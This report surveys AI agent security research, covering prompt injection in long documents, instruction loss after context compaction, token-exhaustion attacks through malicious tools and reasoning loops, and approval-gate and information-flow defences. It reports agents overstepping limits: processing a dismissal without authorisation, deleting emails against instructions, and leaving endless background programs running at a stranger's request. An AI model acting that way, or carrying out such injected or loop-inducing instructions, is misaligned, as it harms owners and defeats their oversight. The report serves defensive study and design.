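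These conversations didn't contain the long documents and tool results that fill an agent's context. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real work by testing agents on office tasks governed by company handbooks of 8,000 to 79,000 tokens. The best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 23.5%. The leading scores roughly doubled when one missed requirement was allowed, but that requirement was often an approval or a hold. In one task, GPT-5.5 looked for the written authorisation it needed to dismiss an employee, found none, and processed the dismissal anyway.

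The sessions were short enough that the software didn't need to compact them, so lost text can't explain these failures. The length of the handbooks may not explain them either. Applying dozens of interlocking rules is hard at any length, and the researchers didn't run the same tasks with shorter handbooks, so the two effects can't be separated.

### Whether long inputs make injection easier

Most tests of prompt injection use inputs of a few hundred tokens at most. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used research papers, CVs, code changes and email threads that ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign followed close to 0% of injections in the short tests, but it followed the injection every time on one set of papers in *LongPIBench*.

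The task changed along with the length, so length alone may not explain this result. The injections asked for a better review of the paper, which is close to what the user had requested. Gong and colleagues had already found, without using long documents, that a SecAlign model was far weaker against injections that resembled the user's request than against unrelated ones. Results also varied widely between tasks that all involved long text. Against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, the same attack always worked on papers but worked on only 25% of email threads.

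*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by keeping the questions the same while the texts get longer. It took 694 questions with short source texts and expanded each text to about 4,000 words on the same topic. On three open models, existing defences lost accuracy or security as the texts grew. This is better evidence that length matters, but the models are well behind the current leading models, and 4,000 words is short for a working agent.

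There is little direct evidence that an attacker can make a current model lose its instructions by deliberately flooding it with text. MindStudio's description of the attack includes no measurements. In the closest experiment, Chen added bulk text to the session before compaction, and the violation rate was 26%, slightly below the 30% without the added text. The test always compacted the session, so it couldn't measure the most obvious danger, which is that a flood triggers a compaction that would not otherwise have happened. Yue's inbox triggered one by accident, and an attacker could presumably do so on purpose with a few large attachments. Chen also found that hostile text can influence what a summary leaves out.

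### Keeping the instruction in place

The most direct countermeasure is to limit how much outside text reaches the model. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a research agent that reads web pages cut to 20,000 characters, under a fixed overall budget. Such a cap stops one page from filling the context and limits the bill. But the agent never sees the text after the cut, and an injection easily fits into 20,000 characters.

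Phan and colleagues select text by relevance instead. Their filter splits the source into short passages, scores them on how closely they relate to the user's question and to one another, and passes on only the highest-scoring ones. On the 4,000-word texts, fixed attacks succeeded at most 3.31% of the time, though an attacker who knew how the filter worked reached 23.20%. The method suits questions with short answers, but would work less well for an agent that had to check every clause of a contract.

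Other countermeasures restore the instructions after compaction. Chen had the software store the rules separately and insert them word for word after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero in all seven models, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. The protection was weaker against text that impersonated the operator, which is expected given the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

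To identify the rules, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any standing instruction to a list. The list captured over 90% of these instructions, and compliance rose from about 54%, barely better than guessing on a two-choice test, to between 93% and 96%. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, instructions in a stranger's email shouldn't get onto the list.

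Restoring an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated Yue's instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Restored rules can also be out of date. In a small test by Zhu and Yuan, models given a stored rule that the user had since changed followed the old version 74.3% of the time.

MindStudio suggests having a separate agent summarise long documents, so that the main agent never reads the full text. This should prevent most flooding. If the summarising agent has no tools, an injection can't make it send or delete anything. But the summary can pass the injection on to the main agent. *LongPIBench* tested an injection meant to add a link to the summary of an email thread, and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B included the link in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the wording. Compaction carries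 the same risk, and may increase it by mixing the owner's words and a stranger's into one account. *Wait...what was I doing?* includes user complaints about agents that mistake who said what after compaction.

None of this guarantees that an agent will obey an instruction to wait for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws this lesson from the email incident and notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can enforce rules in the application itself that allow, ask about or deny an action. Panavas and colleagues likewise recommend enforcing hard controls outside the model. Such a rule is outside the conversation, so truncation and compaction can't remove it and other text can't dilute it. If Yue's software had required her approval for every deletion, the first delete call would have waited for her answer even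 if the summary had dropped her instruction.

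## How attackers run up an agent's token use

Because the model reads the whole conversation again at every step, the number of tokens it reads grows much faster than the number of steps. Suppose a session starts with *c* tokens, and each step adds *a* tokens that the software sends again later. The first step reads *c* tokens, the second reads *c* + *a*, and the third reads *c* + 2*a*. Over *n* steps, the total number of tokens the model reads is

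*n* × *c* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the second grows roughly with the square of that number. If the session starts at 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the agent reads 140,000 tokens over ten steps and 2.7 million, about 19 times as many, over fifty.

An attacker can increase *a* by making the agent's tools return more text, or increase *n* by keeping the agent busy for longer. They can also make the model write more, and output tokens cost more than input tokens.

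### What a long session costs

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, input costs $1.12 for the ten-step session and $21.60 for the fifty-step session. The longer session's input would cost $27 on GPT-6 Astra and 27 cents on GPT-6 Luna, at the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* in early November 2026.

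Caching cuts the input cost of the fifty-step session from $21.60 to about $1.55. Reading stored text costs only $0.20 per million tokens on Fable 5.2. Storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than ordinary input, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The session stores 103,000 different tokens once, and the other 2.6 million are repeats read from the cache. With caching, the ten-step session costs about 25 cents, so the fifty-step session costs about six times as much for five times the steps.

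The developer has to turn caching on, and the stored copy expires. If a slow tool keeps the agent waiting for ten minutes, a five-minute copy will have expired, and the developer pays to store the whole conversation again with the next request. Storing the copy for an hour costs twice the ordinary input price.

Caching also doesn't reduce the cost of output. On Fable 5.2, one output token costs as much as 200 cached input tokens, so if most of an agent's input is cached, an attacker can do more damage by making it write than by making it read.

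### Long answers and long reasoning

The earliest attacks of this kind used questions designed to make a chatbot write very long and often irrelevant answers (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, *Beyond Max Tokens*, 2026). Developers can cap the cost by limiting the length of a single response. The attack is also easy to notice, for example when a user asks for a train time and gets a twenty-page answer.

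Extra token use is harder to notice when it goes to hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output whether or not the user sees it. In an attack called OverThink, the attacker plants an unrelated problem in text that the model retrieves. The model spends reasoning tokens on the problem and then answers the user's question as usual.

Zhou and colleagues reproduced OverThink to compare it with their own attack. They put the extra problem in the user's question because their tests had no retrieved documents. The effect varied widely between models. On one set of questions, GLM-4.5-Air's average output rose from 634 tokens to 12,580, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose only from 260 to 389. Both increased averages were below the limit of 16,384 tokens per response, which covers both reasoning and the visible answer.

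### Large results that stay in the conversation

Agents take in much more text than chatbots do. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens, a long documentation page 25,000, and a research paper PDF 125,000. If an agent opens such a paper and then runs forty more steps, the model rereads the paper at each step, which adds up to five million tokens. On Fable 5.2 this costs $40 without caching and a little over $2 with it.

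*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which the attacker controls the results of a service the owner has already connected to the agent. The owner's task and the tool's name and description stay the same, so a list of approved tools doesn't help.

In a small test with GPT-5.5, the agent had to find facts in a three-page document. When the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the first page, each of the next three requests was 404 to 407 tokens longer than without padding. When they padded every page, the three requests were longer by 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens. The agent found the right facts in all eight sessions, though two had unexplained jumps in their token counts and the researchers left them out of the comparison. The increases are tiny, but they grow as the formula predicts.

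The main experiment covered 243 runs, some without an attack, on six families of models from GPT-4o to Qwen-3-235B, all well behind the current leading models. The researchers tried six kinds of attack. Four enlarged the tool's results in different ways, one encouraged the model to write more, and one led it through a series of tools.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the paper's headline amplification of 14,293 times by dividing all the input in a session by the input of its first request. An amplification factor normally compares the tokens used under attack with the tokens used for the same task without an attack. By the paper's measure, the fifty-step session at the start of this section would have an amplification of 540 even with no attacker.

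Their dollar figures are more informative. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal one. But the normal sessions involved a different task, so this isn't a clean comparison either. When the researchers compared attacked and normal sessions of exactly four steps, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%, and one kind of attack didn't raise it noticeably.

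That estimate probably understates the danger, because fixing the number of steps takes away one of the attacker's main advantages. In the larger experiment, excess input had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of steps in the session. Many attacks achieved little because the model stopped early.

### Long chains of tool calls

The largest increases come from making the agent call tools repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues studied this with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an agent use software written by other people. They changed only the text that a tool shows to the model. The altered tool withheld its real result over a series of calls and required the model to write at length in each one. A limit on response length applies to each call separately, so the total can be several times the limit.

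Six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, were tested on 464 questions that each needed a single tool. Under attack, they wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per question, 65.5 to 658 times as many as normal. At Fable 5.2's output price, Llama's 81,830 tokens on one set of questions would cost $3.27, compared with about one cent for its usual 260.

The factors vary widely mainly because the models' normal runs differed so much in length. The amount written under attack differed between models by a factor of less than two, but the normal amount ranged from 87 to 1,298 tokens. Mistral Large had the highest factor, 658, because its normal answers were very short, even though its attacked runs were also the shortest. A long task that already used 50,000 tokens would presumably show a much smaller factor.

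The attack also affects organisations that run models on their own hardware. It used roughly 100 to 560 times as much energy and cut the speed of other work on the same machines by about half, so other users of a shared system would notice a delay.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the agent needs the altered tool for its task. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *Overthinking Loops in Agents* that an attack can also use tools the agent doesn't need. They added 14 tools, on three servers, to an agent's normal collection. These tools did only trivial work, but their descriptions and replies prompted the agent to repeat itself, keep refining an answer or take on side tasks. Each call looked reasonable given the one before it, but together the calls formed a loop.

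The effect was greatest in Qwen-Code, a coding agent that already had 44 ordinary tools. The researchers gave it seven programming problems that all five models could solve in a normal installation. DeepSeek-V3.2 used 5.5 times its usual number of tokens. MiniMax-M2 used 142.4 times its usual number, and its average time per problem rose from 82 seconds to 38 minutes.

GLM-4.6 had a lower factor, 101.3, but used by far the most tokens, an average of 33.8 million per problem. If nearly all of these were repeated input, they would cost about $270 at Fable 5.2's ordinary price and $7 at its cached price. Turning on caching could affect the owner's bill more here than the choice of model.

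A simpler general-purpose agent used at most 14.6 times its normal number of tokens. Adding harmless tools didn't weaken the attack. With GLM-4.7 on a set of coding questions, the agent used 7.6 times its normal number when it had only the attacker's tools and 14.6 times when it also had 100 ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that calls to ordinary tools break up the pattern and make the loop less obvious, but they didn't test this.

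They also tried a method that shortens a model's reasoning, but it didn't reliably help. With it, DeepSeek-V3.2 still used more than 15 times its normal number of tokens on a set of maths problems. The formula would predict this, since shortening each step makes little difference if there are far more steps.

These models date from 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo et al., 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in November, and its attacks increased the number of requests by up to 94 times. One agent that normally needed five tool calls to set up a chat channel made 200, the most the test allowed.

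### Why the task can still come out right

In the *OverServe* tests, every attacked run still passed the checks for its original task. The agent created a working chat channel and then did the extra work.

This is possible because the conversation usually doesn't include the cost of the session. The software that runs the agent tracks that cost, but the model receives only the task and the latest results, and it chooses whichever action looks like progress. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a result can be relevant and correctly formatted and still cause a lot of unnecessary processing. It doesn't have to contain false statements or forbidden requests.

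In Zhou and colleagues' attack, the tool eventually returns its real result unchanged, so the model has the information it needs to answer. Llama 3.3 70B completed 96.2% of tasks correctly under attack on one set of questions, compared with 98.1% normally. Other models did less well. Llama-DeepSeek-70B fell from 95.4% to 76.3% on the other set. The researchers counted only runs that had both inflated token use and a correct answer, so some of this gap may come from runs where the attack failed to inflate token use. Monitors that look for harmful content rarely flagged the attacked runs.

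Lee and colleagues found that the attack can sharply reduce accuracy, depending on the task. On difficult science questions, most models stayed within about 10% of their usual accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On a standard set of coding questions, three of the models fell below 10% accuracy, and the researchers had to stop some of the Qwen-Code runs before they produced an answer. They think coding and maths suffer more because the model checks its work repeatedly, and each check is another chance to enter the loop or spoil a correct answer.

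A user may notice that a coding agent has failed, but may have no reason to question an agent that looked something up and got it right. The answer may arrive late, but the extra token use appears only on the bill, which the user sometimes never sees. Yu and colleagues consider business software sold for a fixed subscription, where the software company pays for the tokens and the customer pays the same whatever the agent does. In that case, the attacker can be the customer, who has no reason to complain about the extra tokens.

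### Limiting what goes back to the model

Zhang and colleagues' defence runs just before the software sends the conversation back to the model. First, it can shorten old tool results. They compared keeping every result in full, deleting the older ones, and replacing the older ones with short factual summaries generated by ordinary code rather than a model. Keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. But on twelve tasks that needed the older results, the agent completed only two when those results were deleted. With the summaries, it completed ten on one provider's model and eleven on another's.

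Before each new request, the software also checks the input's size, its growth since the last request, the number of tool calls the agent has made, and the session's cost so far. If any of these is over its limit, the session stops. The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against strict, moderate and relaxed versions of these limits, and all three versions stopped every attack. This is a fairly easy test, because a recorded attack can't adapt to the limits. In 25 live attack sessions, the checks stopped 23 and a provider's own limit on request size stopped the other two.

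The check on growth caught most of the attacks and raised false alarms in only two of 1,050 normal runs. The limit on tool calls was much more disruptive. The moderate version allowed five tool steps in a row and interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed eight to twelve steps. It also limited each request to 20,000 tokens, which the ordinary session at the start of this section would exceed at its ninth step.

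The researchers then changed the rule to count a long chain of calls against the agent only if its input was also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 tasks, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 attacks. However, the researchers had used those 60 tasks to design the rule, and the separate ten-cent spending limit still stopped seven of them. Real tasks vary far more in length and cost than these, so each owner would have to set the limits for their own work.

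Few developers seem to have such safeguards in place. Zhang and colleagues examined the full code of 95 public projects for MCP servers and connections, and found at least one safeguard of this kind in 17. Only one project limited cost. They reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit, who closed the report and replied that the application running the agent is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model. That division of labour is reasonable, but it means an owner can't assume a tool's developer has dealt with the problem.

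### Agents in a live laboratory

Most of these experiments used benchmark tasks and short sessions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents around the clock for two weeks, with their own email accounts, storage and access to Discord. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Twenty researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

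In one case, an owner panicked and shut down one of two agents that seemed to be stuck replying to each other. A person had actually been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried four ways to create a real loop, using requests from someone who didn't own the agents.

The first attempt failed. The agent checked its files for changes, waited about three minutes and stopped. In the second, the agent started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. The third led to a confused exchange between two agents that ended on its own after about six minutes. In the fourth, the researchers told two agents to keep responding to each other's messages. The agents did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

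Sixty thousand tokens over nine days is very little. Even if all of them were output tokens, they would cost $2.40 at Fable 5.2's price, and the attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* used about as many on a single question. The background programs may be more worrying. They used computing power rather than tokens, but a stranger's routine request had left them running on the owner's machine with no end date.

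In a second case, the attack used up storage. A researcher who didn't own the agents asked two of them to remember every conversation, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher also sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and the email server stopped working after ten of them. The agents never told their owner about the growing storage use. This was a denial of service but not token exhaustion, although the memory files would also use up tokens if the agents later read them.

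### Whether anyone has done this for real

In all of these studies, researchers attacked systems they controlled. None of the papers reports a confirmed case of someone deliberately running up the bill of an agent in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not assess how common such attacks are or why anyone would carry them out. The nearest example from the open web is the endless page that Google found, which was apparently meant to deter AI readers in general rather than to attack a particular victim.

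Motive may be part of the explanation. Token exhaustion usually costs the victim money without giving the attacker anything, unlike stealing an access key or a cryptocurrency wallet, so it makes most sense for a competitor or someone with a grudge. The costs in real use may also be lower than the largest published increases suggest. Clawdrain, an attack that researchers tested on a realistic OpenClaw installation, increased token use by about six to seven times.

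Real attacks could go unrecognised because agents also waste many tokens when no one is attacking them. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a failed tool call can make the software resend the whole history, and how repeated failures lead to runaway growth in token use. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents that were not under attack, GPT-5.5 repeated itself in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% of runs on tasks of eleven steps or more.

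An owner who finds an unusually large bill will tend to blame the agent, and will usually be right. But the owner can't tell from the total whether an attacker caused the excess. To find out, the owner would need a record of what each tool returned and what the agent did next.

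## How an approval gate works

An approval gate gives an agent's owner a chance to stop a harmful tool call before it runs, instead of only finding out what went wrong from a record afterward. The software checks each tool call against a set of rules, then allows it, denies it, or shows a person a description of the action and waits for an answer. It enforces that answer and may save it for later calls.

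The designer's choices at each of these steps together determine what the gate can stop and how often it interrupts.

### Which actions need approval

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require approval, then allow rules. According to Anthropic, the first matching rule decides, even if a later rule is more specific. Suppose an email assistant worked this way, and its owner denied all email to outside addresses but allowed email to a printing supplier. The software would block email to the supplier too. This order makes exceptions to a ban inconvenient, but it also prevents a careless permission from overriding one.

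Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a similar gate, which sends any action that no rule allows or denies to a person. They classify actions by reversibility and potential harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle group, where the agent goes ahead but the user gets a notice and can undo the action. It puts sending an email in this group, which seems wrong for an assistant that reads strangers' messages, because the owner can't take back a confidential email once an attacker has it.

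Some products require approval depending on where the action takes effect. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, agents can edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder. One reason is that an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings. OpenAI applies a similar rule to its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Codex can connect to expected internet addresses, can't connect to unwanted ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also always asks before using a connected tool that is labelled destructive. This helps only if the tool's developer has labelled it correctly.

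### Whether the rule is in the software or the prompt

An owner can also tell the agent to ask first, as Summer Yue did with her inbox. The instruction influences which calls the model outputs, but the software still carries out all of them. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, GPT-5.2 sometimes did not follow such an instruction.

Rules that the software enforces, like Claude Code's, apply whether or not the model follows them, but they work only if the software recognises the action. This is easy when the assistant has one tool for sending email. It's harder when a coding agent can write its own commands, and Anthropic warns that a rule based on a command's text isn't a security boundary around the program named in the command. It recommends enforcing limits that must hold with a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach.

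### What the person sees

A typical Claude Code approval request shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and the command itself. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop being asked about similar ones, or refuse. Some requests also let the user switch to an automated reviewer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends showing the agent's reason for the action, what it will change and how to undo it.

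*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself, so even a complete description of it may not be enough. For example, a request to send the supplier a list of invoices looks ordinary, but the owner can't judge it without knowing whether an earlier step took the list from the supplier's own account or from another customer's.

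For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. Whether they let an agent act depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The researchers recommend that approval requests distinguish what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, an email assistant may have permission to forward messages when nobody has asked it to forward any.

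Researchers have also shown that an approval request can misdescribe the action behind it. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes that a separate, trusted program show the person the real action and tie the approval to it, so that no other action can run under that approval. The person may still misunderstand what they see. The program also has to flag whatever it can't interpret, which can produce a lot of requests. Weng's prototype flagged 87% of 28,798 ordinary commands for this reason.

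### Refusals, remembered answers and silence

If the owner refuses to let the assistant forward a message, the assistant might paste the text into a reply instead. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. In Claude Code, a user who refuses an action can add a comment, and the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues. Without a comment, the agent normally stops. Anthropic explains that developers who build on its software can also let users change an action before approving it, so an owner could correct a recipient's address without starting again.

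An approval gate can remember a user's answer so the user doesn't have to repeat it, but the software has to decide which later actions the answer covers. In Claude Code, permanent approval for a type of command carries over to later sessions in the same project, while approval to edit files ends with the session. Claude Code offers either kind of approval only when the request can show the user everything it would allow.

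*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes attaching an approval to a decision. If the owner has agreed to a reply to the supplier, the agent could make the tool calls needed to write and send it without asking again, but it would need a separate approval for anything beyond that reply. But the software must then judge which calls belong to the decision, which is much harder than matching a tool's name.

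*The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that if users always approve a type of action, the software might start allowing it automatically. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired of answering. Their caution seems right where injection is a risk, because fifty harmless emails to outside addresses are weak evidence that the fifty-first is harmless if a stranger's text prompted it.

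When nobody answers an approval request, Anthropic's software can wait indefinitely, or the developer can save the session and resume it later. For agents that run unattended, Anthropic provides a mode that denies any tool call that would otherwise need a person's approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists reminding the user, stopping the task or falling back on a safe default as ways to handle an unanswered request. For an email assistant, a safe default would be to save the message as a draft.

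### What commercial products offer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares five commercial agents with 21 research proposals that let individual users control an agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents in May and June 2026 by granting permissions, assigning tasks under each setting and then trying to revoke the permissions.

Four of the five asked the user about individual actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode controls a remote browser, and users couldn't set any permissions for that browser. The agent opened Gmail there without asking, although chat mode needed permission to do so.

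Claude's chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The chatbot still created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected, apparently because an automated reviewer had inferred permission from the user's request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm because someone still has to send it. But users couldn't tell from the setting when they would be asked, and they couldn't turn the reviewer off without blocking the tool entirely.

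Codex was more open about its automated reviewer, which was off by default. But users could only turn it on for all tools in a session at once, so they couldn't leave file edits to the reviewer and keep decisions about email for themselves. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users couldn't withdraw a session's access to a folder within the app once they had granted it, and the session still had access when reopened.

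Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent approval requests and an automated reviewer they can't inspect or control. The products are closed, so Michael and Roesner could observe only their outward behaviour, and the products may have changed since. Hands-on testing can still show that a setting doesn't do what its label suggests.

Twelve of the research proposals reduce the work of setting permissions, eleven state rules in a formal language with a precise meaning, and twelve enforce rules without relying on a model's judgement, but none fully does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allow. Nearly all the proposals address actions that the user didn't authorise, and Michael and Roesner recommend that future work also consider attacks that use up the user's tokens.

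### Asking less by restricting the agent

A third option is to limit what the agent can reach, so that fewer of its actions need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, describes a sandbox in which Claude Code can change files only in the current project's folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The agent asks for permission only when it needs to go beyond those limits. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%.

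Both limits are necessary because an agent with free network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with free access to files could change the settings that confine it. Anthropic's figure measures interruptions, not attacks, so it doesn't show that the remaining 16% of requests were the dangerous ones. In a later post from May 2026, Anthropic writes that it has put more engineering effort into containment than into any other approach, and that many of its most surprising security failures also happened there.

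A sandbox suits a coding agent, which can do most of its work in one folder. An email assistant can't be isolated this way because it has to read messages from strangers and send messages to other people. Its owner could let it send only to addresses in the firm's contact list, but many legitimate messages go to new people. To request approval less often without that limit, the software has to consider what influenced each message.

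### Tracking untrusted and confidential data

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Microsoft, does this with information-flow control, an old technique from computer security. The software attaches two labels to each piece of data, one marking it as trusted or untrusted and the other recording who may read it. When the software combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people who could read every part may read it.

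The model's context has labels too. Once the model reads an untrusted email, its context becomes untrusted, and so does every decision it makes from then on. The software applies this rule without checking whether the email contains an attack, so clever wording gives an injection no advantage.

Two rules then determine which calls can run without approval:

- **Trusted action:** the model decided on the call while its context was trusted.
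- **Permitted flow:** the call sends data only to people who may already read it.

Calls with no significant effects always run. A call that sends data out can run if it meets either rule, but other consequential calls, such as one that deletes a file, must meet the first rule. Any call that doesn't meet these conditions goes to a person.

With these rules alone, one untrusted email near the start of a task would trigger an approval request for almost every consequential action afterwards. FIDES, an earlier system that the paper builds on, reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text behind placeholders. Without reading the hidden text, the main model can pass a placeholder to a tool or have a second, isolated model answer a question about the text. The main model can also open the placeholder, but doing so makes its context untrusted.

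The new system, Prudentia, tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Before opening a placeholder, the model must explain why it needs the text and list the calls it expects to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the text, which makes the text trusted. If a harmless email contains ten to-do items that each need a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once or approve ten calls. Endorsement saves nine interruptions, but a user who misses an injection in the email has also approved whatever follows from it.

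### Measuring how much an agent can do alone

Kolluri and colleagues introduce two measures of autonomy. Let *v* be the number of calls in a task that need a person's approval. The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the sum of *v* over all the tasks the agent completes. The task completion rate at *k* (TCR@*k*) is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* at most *k*.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three of them with 0, 1 and 3 approvals, and fails the fourth. Its HITL load is 4. Its TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@3 is 75%, and allowing more approvals wouldn't raise the rate.

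The second measure corrects an unfair comparison. Earlier studies reported that information-flow defences reduced task completion by up to 30%. But in those studies the defended agent could not ask a person for approval, while the undefended agent could take any action without it. In practice, many products would have paused the undefended agent to ask for approval.

The researchers tested four designs on AgentDojo, a set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and averaged the results over five runs. The basic agent needed approval for every consequential call. The second design added labels and the two rules, and the others were FIDES and Prudentia. With GPT-5, the results were:

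| Design | HITL load | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Labels and rules | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Prudentia needed about a seventh as many approvals as the basic agent and completed slightly more tasks. Michael and Roesner class it as demanding for users because it relies on their decisions, but these figures suggest that users have few decisions to make when the model plans well.

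Prudentia did less well with GPT-4o, an older model. Its load was 23.8, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and it completed 61.4% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent. FIDES's low load is partly misleading, since it completed only 56.3% of tasks. The measure ignores failed tasks, so an agent that failed every task would have a load of zero.

On WASP, a test that uses simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia needed no approvals with any of four models, and no attack diverted it. The basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, and injected text diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases when nobody stepped in. But WASP is the easiest case for the method, because the tasks were only to comment on a post or vote for it, and the model never had to read the untrusted text.

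None of these tests involved real users. The researchers counted the approvals an agent would need when nobody was attacking it, and assumed that a person would grant those and refuse any harmful call they were asked to approve. The security guarantee depends on correct labels and trustworthy tools, so it doesn't cover a tool whose own description contains an injection.

Prudentia also uses more tokens. With GPT-4o, an average task cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents, depending on the type of work, roughly four to ten times as much as with labels and rules alone. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't yet tried to reduce this. A few cents is probably a good price for sparing an office worker several interruptions, but the total would be significant for an agent that runs thousands of tasks a day.

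### The email assistant with two different gates

In the earlier example, the owner wants to tell the printing supplier that payment will go out on Friday. If the gate covers every action, the assistant needs approval to search the mailbox, to open the newest message and to send the reply. The owner learns little from the first two requests. If the message contains an injected instruction to forward other mail, and the model follows it, the owner sees another request, this time with an unfamiliar address. An attentive owner will refuse it. But twenty such replies a day would produce sixty ordinary requests, and the owner may not notice a bad one among them.

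The second gate requires the owner's approval only when untrusted text could have influenced a message that leaves the firm. Searching and opening need no approval. The software hides the text of the supplier's message from the main model, which doesn't need it because the owner has already said what the reply should contain. If the supplier's address comes from the firm's contact list, nothing untrusted has influenced the reply, and the software sends it without approval. The injected instruction never reaches the main model, so the model doesn't try to forward anything, and the attack fails without the owner receiving any approval requests.

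If the owner instead asks the assistant to answer the supplier's questions, the model has to read the message, and its context becomes untrusted. The reply then needs approval, and so does any attempt to forward mail outside the firm. The owner gets one approval request if the message is honest and probably two if it is malicious. Human review is also most useful here, because the owner may know whether the supplier's claims are true when the assistant can't check them.

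The second gate has gaps that the first doesn't. It would have let through the resignation letter in OpenAI's test of Atlas, which went to the user's own chief executive. It also wouldn't have stopped the deletions in Yue's inbox, because deleting an email sends nothing. Kolluri and colleagues' full set of rules would cover deletion but would produce more approval requests. Those rules, though, are meant to replace approvals only as a defence against attacks, not as a check on the model's mistakes. If the owner typed Friday and the assistant wrote Thursday, the first gate would give the owner a chance to notice, while the second would let the message through without requesting approval.

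## How well people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them

An approval gate stops a harmful action only if the person asked to approve it refuses. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would refuse every harmful call when they counted the approvals an agent would need. Few studies have tested that assumption, and in one with more than a thousand participants, most people approved a command they should have refused.

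### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

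Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the rest approved it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

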